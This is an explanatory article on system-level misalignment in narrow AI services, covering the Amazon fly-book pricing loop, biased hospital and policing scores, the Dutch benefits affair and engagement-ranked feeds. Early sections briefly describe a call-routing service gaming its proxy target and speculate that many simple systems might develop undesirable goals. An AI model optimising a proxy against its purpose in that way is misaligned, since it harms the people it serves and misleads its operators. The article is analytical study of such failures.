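# Unintended consequences of interacting AI services, and misalignment in narrow deployed systems

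## What narrow AI services are and how several of them can fail together

An AI service is a system that performs one bounded task for a client, such as ranking the posts in a feed, scoring loan applicants or setting the price of a product. It may use machine learning or a few lines of fixed rules, but in both cases someone decides its inputs, outputs and measure of success in advance. The operator is the organisation that deploys the service and chooses its objective. A bank that uses a credit-scoring model is its operator, even if the bank bought the software from another firm.

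Operators can rarely write down what they want in a form that a computer can optimise, so they pick something countable that tends to go along with it. For example, the operator of a video site wants satisfied viewers and can count the minutes they watch. Minutes watched is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its operator or the public wants. But some people watch for hours out of habit and wish they had not, and their minutes are counted the same as anyone else's.

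Component misalignment occurs when one system pursues an objective that differs from the purpose it was deployed for. Suppose a phone company sets a call-routing service to keep the average call short, hoping that customers will get help sooner. The service can meet that target by steering customers with difficult problems into menus until they hang up, which defeats its purpose. An engineer could find the fault by comparing that one service's behavior with its purpose.

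System-level misalignment occurs when several systems together produce an outcome that none of their operators wanted, or that harms the public, though each works as specified. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine an automated assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance. If everybody has one, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty in the evening, and nobody can get a table, although every assistant has done what its user asked. A rough way to distinguish this from misalignment in a single component is to ask whether the harm would remain if all the other systems were inactive. If so, the fault lies in the component rather than the combination; otherwise, the combination is at fault.

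AI researchers usually use "emergent misalignment" to mean an effect inside a single language model. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, and it then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. System-level misalignment can arise without any such change in a model, as it did in 2011 between two programs too simple to have learned anything.

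### The $23.7 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* on Amazon. The book, a classic of developmental biology published in 1992, was out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the page over the next days and worked out the two rules behind the prices, which he described in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

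Once a day a seller named profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Those two steps make a round, and a round multiplies bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

This is a feedback loop because each program's output changes the data that later becomes its input. The loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied in each round, is 1.268. A change in price dies away if the gain is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Here, a price of p becomes p × 1.268ⁿ after n rounds. A $100 book costs about $1,080 after ten rounds and about $11,600 after twenty, and it passes $1 million in the 39th.

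The prices Eisen recorded fit this closely. When profnath's price was $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule gave a price of about $2,198,177. Two rounds later, the calculated price is $3,536,674, and the listed price was $3,536,675.57. Ten rounds from the same start, the calculated price is about $23.7 million, and the listed price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Each rule has a plausible business reason. A seller with a copy in stock wants to undercut its rivals by as little as possible. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes the Financial Times on third-party software that let sellers keep their prices, say, $1 below their rivals', so profnath's approach was ordinary. Always charging more than the competition looks stranger, but Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book. Bordeebook had far more customer ratings than most sellers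 and could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted name. It would then have to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, and its higher price would cover that purchase and leave a profit.

Each program also behaves well by itself. Against a human seller who holds the price at $100, profnath's rule sets a steady price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets one of $127.06. Testing either program alone would not have turned up a million-dollar book, because the gain depends on both rules. Since profnath undercut by only 0.17%, any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would have brought the gain over 1, and a smaller markup above that threshold would only have slowed the climb. If both sellers had run profnath's rule, the gain would have been about 0.997 and both prices would have fallen towards zero.

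Eisen pointed out that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced, but both precisely followed the rules their sellers had set. A price ceiling would not have fixed the loop. With a limit of $500, a $100 book would still have climbed for about a week and then stayed at $500. Each seller lacked information about the other's rule that it could not have found by inspecting its own code.

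On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*), which suggests that someone had corrected the number but left the pricing rules running. The damage was slight, since anyone who needed the book could still buy a used one. The computing association USENIX (2019) calls the pair of programs a trivial example of a complex system, with several interacting parts, a state that persists from day to day and a feedback loop.

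### Failures that no component contains

Engineers knew about this pattern before it affected the booksellers. In 2006, the computer scientist Mogul argued in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* that as software grew and became more interconnected, it would increasingly behave in unwanted ways that are hard to predict from its components. He called for research into the causes and for tools to predict and diagnose this behavior. One of his examples was London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed when crowds walked across it, but most came from operating systems and networks. Rushby observes in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that in most of these computing examples, performance or fairness got worse but nothing broke outright.

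Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews for a Brown University course, thought it unclear whether such failures are anything more than bugs. Ants and drivers act without seeing the whole, he wrote, but the person who writes software generally does see it, so an architect who fails to predict a system's behaviour has built a buggy system. This objection is fair for software with one architect, but it is much weaker where separate firms write the parts, as with profnath and bordeebook, whose combined system had no architect.

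Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, is wary of the word "emergence" and attributes such failures to ignorance. He shows how they can occur even when the parts have been formally proved correct. Engineers verify that components A and B together deliver a property P, and that A and C together deliver a property Q. Then they connect all three. Some behaviour of C that nobody had considered interferes with the interaction between A and B, and P fails, even though A and B are working correctly and C is doing what Q requires. There may also be a property that nobody thought to require because it has no meaning at the level of the parts. The concept of a collision, for example, doesn't apply to a car's brakes or steering taken separately. Rushby says this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue similarly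 in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour in AI components does not always produce good behaviour in the whole, so investigators have to assess the effects on the whole.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) applies the argument to machine learning and connects it to proxies. Manheim describes an agent that works from a simplified model of the world and optimises a metric that stands in for its goal. Strong optimisation pushes the world into states where the metric no longer tracks the goal. Even if each of several agents optimises only weakly, their combined effect may push the world into those states.

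One of Manheim's toy models makes this exact. Each agent i controls a quantity xᵢ and sees only that. Their shared goal is worth a + Σxᵢ if the total is at or below a threshold T, and a − Σxᵢ if it is above. If T is 10 and each agent chooses 4, two agents reach a total of 8, and the goal is worth a + 8. A third agent that also chooses 4 brings the total to 12, and the goal is then worth a − 12, although nothing any agent can observe has changed. Fishing fleets in separate waters can destroy a stock in this way, because each sees only its local catch. Manheim calls this failure accidental steering, and he cites the Amazon book as evidence that runaway dynamics are possible even in the simplest cases.

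His list has four more entries. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when research groups compete for grants using resources they could have put into research. The other three involve an opponent and a victim. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of the world. In input spoofing and filtering, it feeds the victim false or selected data. In goal co-option, it takes control of the system on which the victim runs.

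The definition leaves a gap in this scheme. Manheim counts something as a multi-agent failure when an agent's behaviour damages *its own* results because of what other agents do. If two sellers' programs settled on high prices and kept them there, both sellers would be better off and only their customers would lose, so the definition would exclude this case.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

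Hammond and colleagues close that gap by sorting failures into three kinds, based on how closely the agents' objectives agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. To demonstrate it, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the fine-tuning failed in two. The fine-tuning caused the failures, even though each convention works well among drivers who share it.

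Conflict is failure among agents whose objectives only partly overlap. It includes much more than fighting, because it covers any outcome that the agents could have made better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. The restaurant bookings are one example.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically between firms that ought to be competing. Hammond and colleagues mention the book about flies in a footnote to their discussion of collusion in markets, but the example fits poorly there. Collusion benefits the colluding parties, and two sellers each asking millions of dollars for the book are very unlikely to have sold a copy. Under the definitions above, the case is a conflict, since both sellers would have done better at ordinary prices.

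The same researchers list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. Agents may know different things (information asymmetries), small changes may spread between them (network effects), and training and competition may favour harmful traits (selection pressures). Systems that adapt to one another may become unstable (destabilising dynamics), as when trading algorithms contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Agents may also be unable to make credible promises (commitment and trust), a group may acquire abilities or goals that no member has (emergent agency), and connections between agents give attackers new ways in (multi-agent security).

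They are mainly concerned with advanced agents, but they hold that many of the risks also apply to simpler systems. Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services is associated with the hope that such systems would be inherently safer. They doubt that narrowness alone is a protection, and suggest that large numbers of simple systems might still develop undesirable goals or capabilities. They call this possibility speculative and the present understanding of it rudimentary at best.

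Deployed services can reach this outcome through several mechanisms, which differ in what transmits the effect, who bears the loss, and how fast the harm develops. Who bears the loss matters in practice because operators have a reason to look for the fault when they are losing money but not when they are gaining. Darius and colleagues contrast sudden disasters, such as a blackout in a power grid run by AI, with slow erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media.

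| Mechanism | What carries the effect | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A decision system optimises a proxy and shapes its own later data | The system's past decisions | The people it judges; the operator may see only data that seem to confirm the system |
| Recommendation systems, their users and writers adapt to one another | Clicks, and what people write to attract them | Users and the public, while the operator's measure may be rising |
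| Services act for rival clients or draw on one resource | The resource, such as road space | Usually the clients themselves |
| Pricing algorithms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement (tacit collusion) | Rivals' published prices | Customers; the operators gain |
| Many institutions rely on one algorithm, or on algorithms with shared parts (algorithmic monoculture) | Nothing passes between the institutions; they make the same mistakes | The person whom all of them turn down |
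| Fast automated systems set one another off | Orders and signals that travel faster than people can intervene (tight coupling) | Often the operators, within minutes |
| AI agents, built on language models and working through many steps with little supervision, meet other agents | Messages, offers and shared tools | Any of the parties, or outsiders |

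## Decision systems that optimise a stand-in and then shape their own data

Hospitals, police forces and benefits offices have more cases than their staff can review, and many use a score to decide which cases come first. Someone chooses a recorded quantity as the target for the score, and the developer trains a model on past cases to predict it as closely as possible. The operator sets a threshold and acts on cases that score above it, for example by having a nurse call, sending a patrol car or opening a file. These actions produce records that are used in the next round of training.

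A score can depart from its purpose at any of these steps. If the target is a poor proxy, better training only makes the model predict that proxy more accurately. A threshold can mean that one person gets help while another with nearly the same score gets none. An operator that acts mainly on cases above the threshold learns little about the rest. For example, an employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them.

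### A hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness

Large American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such product's inputs, scores and target, and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders seldom see together. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

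The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted each patient's total medical cost for the coming year, using the previous year's insurance claims. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

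The score predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The score could predict cost well and still not reflect this difference in health because insurers and patients spent an average of $1,801 less a year on the care of a Black patient than on that of a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to bias and distrust between doctors and patients. Even a perfect forecast of cost would therefore have ranked many sick Black patients below equally sick White ones.

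The study's headline figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This measures the size of the gap, but the swaps relied on patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance. In a more practical test, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data and changed only the target. In the top 3% of scores, the Black share was 14.1% when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

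The health target was worse at finding high-cost patients. Those it picked accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those picked by the cost target. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, so cost was a defensible target, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that it was the industry standard. Human review did not make up for the effect of using cost as the target. Doctors' decisions produced a programme that was 19.2% Black, while random picks among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

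These figures describe a product as it stood about a decade ago. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026), researchers have since moved from documenting single cases to debating which definition of fairness suits a clinic. Routine checking has lagged behind. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reported that there was no agreed quantitative method for checking deployed models. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026), a systematic review,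 still describes biases that the clinicians and researchers using an algorithm are often unaware of.

The bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found can arise the first time the system is used, without a feedback loop. They did not measure whether a loop also occurred, but one could form if patients left out of the programme had fewer appointments and so lower costs the next year.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

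In policing, the feedback loop causes more of the harm. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that a force can send patrols there. It learns from incidents that residents report or officers discover, and officers can discover crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn model to study the consequences.

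In a simple model, a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer comes across a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each district to receive patrols in proportion to its crime.

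If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. With one ball of each, every final share is equally likely. If the officer had chosen a district by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would have shown that the two districts had the same crime rate.

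Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates of two districts differ at all, the district with more crime ends up with all the patrols. In their example, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B, so B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. The table follows this example from 50 recorded incidents in each district and leaves out random variation. The recorded totals, n_A and n_B, then satisfy n_B/50 = (n_A/50)^1.1, where the exponent 1.1 is the ratio of B's crime rate to A's.

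| Patrols so far | Incidents recorded in A | Incidents recorded in B | Share of patrols now going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50.0% |
| 1,640 | 130 | 143 | 52.4% |
| 9,770 | 500 | 629 | 55.7% |
| 1.4 million | 50,000 | 99,800 | 66.6% |

After about 1,640 patrols the split is correct, but it keeps moving because B's extra patrols produce extra records. At one patrol a day, reaching the third row takes almost 27 years. For districts this similar, the theorem's limit is so far off that chance matters more in the meantime. With 50 balls of each colour and equal crime rates, chance typically shifts the final split by about five percentage points.

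Old records slow this feedback. If a force retrained its model each month on that month's discoveries alone, the odds in B's favour would multiply by 1.1 every time, a loop gain above 1, and after 50 rounds B would have more than 99% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues simulated a case between keeping all records and keeping only the latest, using two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, which imitates software that trains on recent data. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

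Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If the software gives them the same weight as discovered incidents and they follow the true crime rates, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, only slightly too high. For the Oakland pair, it gives 59.9% instead of 56.7%. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial system then used in Los Angeles and other American cities, its forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

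The researchers also found a fix that filters the software's input without changing the software. If 90% of patrols go to A, the force should discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover there, and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10% and the force makes 1,000 visits. Officers discover 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, and filtering leaves nine from each.

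Both the proofs and the repair assume that the crime rates officers and residents record match the true rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, in which case the repair might not work. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show that the feedback loop can run away but do not measure how far any real force's patrols have drifted.

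Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, conclude from this work that an auditor who checks only the current policing algorithm can find it fair and miss a skew that entered earlier, when the police force decided where to look.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory also covers recommendations that shape people's tastes.

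Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once that model is in use. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on each case. In ordinary retraining, the operator collects data under the current model and looks for the settings that would have done best on them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is measured on the data it produces in use.

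Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to the bank. Suppose half of all applicants have a warning sign on file, and 70% of these would default if the bank made no forecast. (The rate is unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) Of the other half, 30% would default without a forecast. Suppose also that the bank's reaction to its forecast moves the default rate by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%.

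The first model forecasts that 70% of the applicants with the warning sign will default. The bank raises their interest rates, and 74% default. The retrained model forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. Repeated retraining leads to the stable model, which forecasts 75%, and 75% default. An auditor who compared its forecasts with the outcomes would find no fault, although the forecast has raised the default rate by five percentage points.

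The optimal model forecasts that 83.3% of applicants with the warning sign will default, but only 76.7% do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.1833 compared with 0.1875), because it pushes people closer to certain default or certain repayment, which makes them easier to predict. The model is optimal only for the loss function that the operator chose, and it is the worst model in this example for applicants with the warning sign.

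Retraining converges here because each round's change is only a fifth of the previous one, which makes the loop gain 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues give a general upper bound on the gain of εβ/γ. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's settings, where the shift is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the settings change, and γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point. If ε is smaller than γ/β, the gain is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting model.

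Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose that an event always happens when the forecast probability is below one half and never happens otherwise, as with a warning that people heed. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If people respond only weakly to predictions, an operator therefore loses little by using the stable model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal, and identifies conditions under which an operator can search for the optimal one directly. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data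 from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges in a wider range of cases, and faster in the paper's experiments.

A stable model can still be wrong. If a police force sends every patrol to district B, its forecast is also stable, because nobody is in district A to record anything that would contradict it. To learn how its own actions have affected the data, an operator needs some cases in which it did not follow the score, such as patrols in randomly chosen districts.

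### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019 the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model. The model scored applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be inaccurate, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) explains, and civil servants checked the applications it selected. Many of the parents the department later pursued had made small administrative mistakes or none, and the repayment demands ruined some of them.

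The model influenced who came under suspicion. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that it used applicants' nationality as an indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, although a less intrusive method was possible. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax authority was, on average, up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for supervisory action as parents of Dutch descent. That average covers every form of supervision, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the model.

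After selection, parents' treatment depended on the law and on officials. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach under which an error could cost a family its entire allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to document €200 of childcare costs could have to repay all of it. If officials decided that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, the parent could not get a payment plan. Officials also pursued parents in groups, accepting the risk that some had obeyed the law. The legislation had no hardship clause, and the administrative courts allowed the harsh approach until October 2019.

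That inquiry's remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality, so its main findings do not depend on anything the model did. A second inquiry covered the use of data. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), blames parliament, the government and the courts for treating mistakes as fraud. It also finds that sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores made the harm worse. Officials could thus receive a score that estimated the chance of an error in a person's application, with no way of knowing what it was based on.

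The same report describes an incentive that resembles a badly chosen target. The department had to justify its enforcement spending with business cases that counted the money it recovered from wrongly paid benefits. This gave it a reason to look for more fraud even where there was none. Under the all-or-nothing approach, recovering a large sum from a parent who had made a trivial error would have looked like success.

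If the department had chosen cases at random, the burden would probably have fallen more evenly, but parents who made small mistakes would still have faced ruinous bills. If repayments had been proportionate and the appeal process had worked, the same biased model would still have discriminated, but the parents it selected would usually have faced only an unpleasant letter and a small correction. The law and its enforcement therefore explain most of the harm's severity, and the model helps explain how the harm was distributed.

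The Australian scheme known as Robodebt differs because the calculation itself was wrong. It compared welfare payments with tax records and relied heavily on averaged income. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and so to owe money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that the method, as used, did not produce accurate results. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier Senate report, put the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people. The government passed many of them to private collectors, who received A$955 million in debts and recovered A$97 million, according to The New Daily (2023).

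IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm. But officials had chosen the formula and kept using it. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on whether six people involved, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, had engaged in corrupt conduct.

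## Recommendation systems, their users and the people who write for them

In the urn model of policing, patrols change the crime records while the crime rates stay fixed. On social media, the behaviour being recorded changes too. What users see can alter what they want to see next, and people who need an audience notice which posts do well and write similar ones.

### How a feed ranker works

When someone opens X (formerly Twitter), the platform gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model then predicts how likely the person is to take each of several actions on each post. X released its ranking code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026). In that code, xAI's *X Algorithm*, the actions include liking, replying, reposting and clicking. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight and adds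 up the results:

score = Σ (weight × P(action)).

Posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. The user's new likes, replies and clicks become training data for the next version of the model. The industry calls all such reactions "engagement", so this process is known as engagement ranking.

The operator chooses the weights. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?* cites a file published with Twitter's code in 2023. Taken at face value, the file made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered worth 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains that the formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as a user marking a tweet "not interested", and that platforms change their weights frequently.

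Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts. In this invented example, a like is always worth one point, and only the value of a comment changes.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| An angry post about immigration | 5% | 4% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

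The photo ranks above the angry post when a comment is worth 5 points and below it when a comment is worth 30. The order flips at about 8.3 points. The predictions are the same in both cases, and a furious comment counts as much as a friendly one.

### Clicks and considered preferences

Clicks and comments have the same weakness as minutes watched, since some come from people who would rather not have seen the post. To separate impulse from preference, researchers compare what users do with their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked.

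For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared tweets picked by Twitter's ranker with chronological tweets in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranker had picked and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all the tweets in random order and asked about each one. Because the chronological tweets reflected the user's own choice of accounts, the difference between the two sets measured what the ranker had added.

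The tweets the ranker selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. (A standard deviation measures the usual spread of answers. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.) The selected tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

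Users slightly preferred the ranker's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was of some use as a proxy for their preferences. It was misleading for political tweets, because users rated the ones the ranker chose 0.18 lower than the ones in the chronological set. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit covered a single moment. Its baseline may also understate the effect, since people often follow accounts the ranker has shown them. Another study compared volunteers' answers to a standard questionnaire about values with the posts they saw on X. Posts from accounts they followed reflected their values, but the values in posts the algorithm tended to amplify correlated negatively with the volunteers' own, according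 to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

### Feeds that change what users want

A ranker can measure a user's wishes badly, and it may also change them. Suppose a user clicks on 6% of the cooking videos in a feed and 5% of the conspiracy videos, but would click on 8% of the conspiracy videos after seeing a hundred of them. A ranker that maximises the chance of the next click always shows cooking and gets 60 clicks from 1,000 videos. A feed of only conspiracy videos gets 5 clicks from the first 100 and 72 from the other 900, for a total of 77.

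An operator that tunes its ranker for long-run engagement therefore has a reason to choose the conspiracy videos, even if nobody at the company wants to change anyone's tastes. As with the bank's forecasts of default, checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because its predictions would match the user's new habits.

A field experiment on X found a related lasting change in the accounts people follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. Users could then choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants were using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some switched the ranking on, some switched it off and others kept the feed they had.

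Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect.

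The researchers' explanation is that people who tried the ranked feed began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. Among those who tried it, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who switched the ranking off still followed the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same material. The researchers also found that, for people who had switched the ranking on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed would be 9 percentage points higher.

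The result is specific to X in 2023, where the ranking favoured conservative posts. Users who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from the rest in unmeasured ways that could explain part of the asymmetry. The experiment also cannot separate a change in taste from persuasion. But it shows that a user's list of followed accounts, which many studies treat as a free choice, partly results from earlier ranking.

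### Publishers, parties and Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the company's product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and start helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, described the aim as connecting people and reducing the time they spent consuming media alone.

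The company also had a business motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reported that likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook devised a points system, known internally as MSI, to measure how "meaningful" interactions were. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It gave reaction emojis, including the angry face, more points than likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021).

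By the company's own measures, the change largely worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped.

Publishers had begun to adjust. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook about a list BuzzFeed had published of things that white people say. The list had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while videos and articles about animals and self-care struggled to find an audience. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

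Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

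In the worked example, once a comment is worth 30 points, the author of the holiday photo can regain first place only by raising its chance of a comment from 1% to about 3.2%, or by attracting many more likes. Adding a provocative question may be the easiest way to do that. Each author who does so makes it harder for the others to be seen unless they do the same. If engineers had tested the new ranker on the posts that existed in 2017, they would have missed this effect, because nobody had yet written the posts it would encourage.

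Most of this evidence is testimony, some of it from people with an interest in the outcome. BuzzFeed had reason to complain, because its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence. In 2019 Nieman Lab reported figures from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated news on Facebook, but it cautioned that such content might have risen even without the algorithm. A Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Still, the Polish team's account is stronger evidence than a trend, because the team directly attributed a change in its own conduct to the ranking.

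Facebook's data scientists proposed several repairs. One was to remove a boost for posts that the system predicted would keep drawing comments and reshares as they passed down a long chain of users. In early tests on civic and health posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and the company made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to an internal memo, so Facebook was judging the repair by the same proxy it was meant to correct.

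### Lerman's account of functional misalignment

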